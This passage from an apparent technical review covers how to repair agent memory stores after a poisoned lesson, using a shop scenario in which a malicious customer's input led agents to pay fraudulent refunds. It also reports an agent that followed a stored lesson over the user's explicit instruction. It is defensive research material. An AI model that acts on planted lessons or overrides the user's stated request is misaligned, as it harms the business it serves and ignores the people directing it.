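There is little evidence on repairing stores shared by several agents. Researchers tested all the repair methods in this section except MemTX on the memory of a single agent or user. MemTX's cases involve several agents, but they are short scripts rather than weeks of honest work built on a bad lesson, so they don't show how much an operator could recover in a store like the shop's.

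Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) present *MemTxn*, a separate system with a similar name. It saves a snapshot of which version of each fact is active before an update, and restores it if a detector finds that the update has gone wrong. It does not trace descendants. They tested it on 68 conversation histories in which a fault had damaged several stored items at once. In the hardest setting, with 16 of 64 active facts affected, MemTxn restored the complete state in every run. A simpler method that undid only the intended change failed every time on two of the four kinds of fault.

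Snapshots work well when the operator notices the problem immediately. After several weeks, restoring the state from before L1 would also discard every honest lesson added since, much as restoring an old checkpoint discards honest training. MemTxn's check on new entries might not have stopped L1 either. It verifies that the words of a new fact appear in the cited source in the same order, and the malicious customer may have said exactly what L1 records. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the check shows that a fact matches its source, not that it is true.

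### Whether repaired memory beats rereading the sources

Instead of repairing derived lessons, the operator could have agents read the surviving sources each time. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared these approaches using intensive care records. Two 7-billion-parameter models had to list each patient's current medications after someone revoked or replaced a document. One method read the current documents for every question. Others kept a memory of extracted facts and summaries, and after the change either rebuilt all of it or repaired only the affected part.

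Local repair needed a fifth to a tenth as many tokens as a complete rebuild. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost.) But on patients reserved for the final test, local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading once Chu also counted those spent creating and using the memory.

Whether memory eventually pays for itself depends on how often agents use it. If it costs F more tokens than rereading to create and repair, and each later use costs u more, the total difference after k uses is

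ΔC(k) = F + k·u

If u is positive, memory never breaks even. In Chu's tests with short records, u was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model, record size and method, because the extracted facts and summaries were longer than the original documents. In the remaining combination, memory used 8,213 more tokens at the start and saved 12.6 tokens per use, so it would have needed about 652 uses to break even.

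Longer records changed the result. At about 10,000 tokens per patient, memory used fewer total tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of this saving was misleading, because some extractions hit a length limit and left information out. Rereading only the documents relevant to the task still used the fewest tokens at every record length, and at 10,000 tokens it used about 5% as many as rereading everything.

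The accuracy results were less clear. When a new document changed the strength of one drug, both models gave the new strength for all 13 patients after rereading, but for only eight or nine after local repair. Whenever the models missed it after a repair, the text they had read contained the new strength, but they left it out of the answer. So a correctly repaired store doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Rereading led to other omissions, though, and when Chu also required the rest of the list to be complete, the differences were not statistically significant.

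None of these tests involved an attacker, and the added documents were irrelevant to the task. A weekly lesson such as L3 condenses many relevant sessions, and hundreds of later sessions may use it, so repairing it could well take less work than rereading its sources. But the shop's rule on identity checks is short and has an official source, so agents could read the policy itself before every refund. This would add very little work and wouldn't depend on the operator having found every descendant of L1.

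### Whether a corrected lesson beats no lesson

Some lessons may not be worth rebuilding even if the repair is easy. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) had an agent fail a task, then gave it feedback until its solution was accepted. They passed the experience to an agent working on a related task, either as it stood after the failure or with the correction included. A third agent did the related task with no earlier experience.

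They used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, which simulates insurance and consulting workflows, and 100 from APEX, which contains banking, legal and consulting work. They ran the APEX pairs twice, once with the first task's files available to the second agent and once with only text passed on. The table gives the percentage of second tasks completed successfully.

| Experience given to the second agent | ThinkingBox | APEX with files | APEX with text only |
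|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Full history, before correction | 23 | 42 | 45 |
| Full history, after correction | 67 | 41 | 45 |
| Extracted procedure, before correction | 35 | 39 | 44 |
| Extracted procedure, after correction | 64 | 42 | 45 |

On ThinkingBox, correcting the full history raised success by 44 percentage points. Deleting the history would have raised it by 19 points, so rebuilding accounts for the other 25. On APEX, the corrected experience was no better than starting afresh.

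The individual runs suggest why. In ThinkingBox, many corrections taught the agent to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, which applied equally to the next customer. In one APEX pair, the corrected lesson described a way of discounting future income that the user had approved for the first task. The second task explicitly asked for a different method, but the agent calculated both results and chose the one from the lesson.

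Zhang and Lin therefore recommend comparing a corrected memory with both its earlier version and a fresh start. An operator validating a new L3 or L4 could do this by running some typical tasks with the entry and some without it. If the entry makes no difference, the operator can leave it out and avoid the risk that it still contains something from L1. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each condition once per task and the failures were ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. The ThinkingBox gains were also less certain when the analysis allowed for similarities between related tasks.

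### Actions that have already happened

Repairing L4 doesn't recover the refunds that agents paid because of it. MemTX's log would identify those refunds if the records linked each payment to the lessons that led to it. The shop could then review the payments, many of which probably went to genuine customers, and try to recover the fraudulent ones.

Li and colleagues explain that when MemTX "compensates" for an action, it logs the decision but does not restore the outside system. It also relies on a fixed list of which tools are reversible, which can be too simple. For example, a shop may be able to cancel a refund in the first hour but not after the bank has processed it.

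Rollback repair reruns some of the agent's steps, which can cause new actions. Rerunning a payment, for example, could send the money twice. Wang and colleagues therefore require tools that the operator can reset or that can safely cancel out the first action. Without such tools, the shop would have to rerun the session against a simulated payment system.

### Copies outside the store

A manager may have pasted L4 into the staff handbook, or another branch may have imported it into its own lesson store. MemTX can quarantine a shared copy if its records link the copy to the original, but pasting text into a document normally leaves no such link. The operator has to search for unlinked copies separately, and may have no access to some of them.

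An outside copy can also bring the lesson back. If an agent later reads the handbook and saves the refund procedure, the store will record it as a new source entry from a trusted company document. This entry has no recorded connection to L1, so MemoRepair would not withdraw it. Blocking the identifiers of deleted entries wouldn't help, because the new entry has a different identifier. The operator could compare new entries with the deleted text, but might miss a reworded copy.

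### Models trained on the lessons

If the shop has used its lessons to train a model, the bad advice may also be in the model's weights. MemoRepair can include such a model among the descendants. Zhao and colleagues tested this with small additions to an LLM, trained on the ToolBench records to use tools. They compared repairing only the store, only the weights, and both.

| What they repaired | Actions that used invalidated entries (%) | Unwanted training suppressed in the weights (%) |
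|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 8.7 |
| Weights only | 83.4 | 85.7 |
| Store only | 0 | 12.5 |
| Both | 0 | 86.4 |

Repairing only the store scored perfectly in the first column but left the weights almost unchanged, so that column evidently doesn't measure influence through the weights. An operator who checked only the store would miss most of what the model had learned. Retraining the additions from clean material suppressed 91.8% of the unwanted training but took more than eight times as much computation as the method in the table.

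In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how a model's weights and its saved memories can recontaminate each other, which they call backflow. A model may reproduce a deleted lesson from its weights and save it as a new memory. A memory that the operator missed may also put the lesson back into the model's prompts, and into its weights at the next training run. Their method first removes the unwanted entries and handles any entries derived from them, then trains the model to give uncertain answers about the deleted content while preserving its other abilities.

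They tested it on a medical model that had to forget 100 exam questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 89.3% to 73.0% when they cleaned both the memory and the weights. It fell to 74.3% when they cleaned only the weights and to 85.7% when they cleaned only the memory. Cleaning both also made it harder to tell from the model's errors which questions it had trained on.

A score of 73.0% may be too low if the goal is to match a model that had never received the content. The cleaned model scored 92.5% on test questions from the same source, and a model that had never seen the 100 forgotten questions would probably have scored about as well on them. The training seems to have suppressed correct medical knowledge along with the memory of the questions. The equivalent for the shop would be a model that became uncertain about refunds in general, when it was meant to confirm the customer's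 identity and then pay.

Wang and colleagues also keep summaries that have other valid sources, so a mixed entry like L3 could still contain the bad line when the next round of training begins. They add that their tracking may miss information that passes between agents through shared knowledge. In a pooled store, a lesson could therefore return to the model through another agent's entries even after the operator cleaned the model and the entries known to descend from L1.
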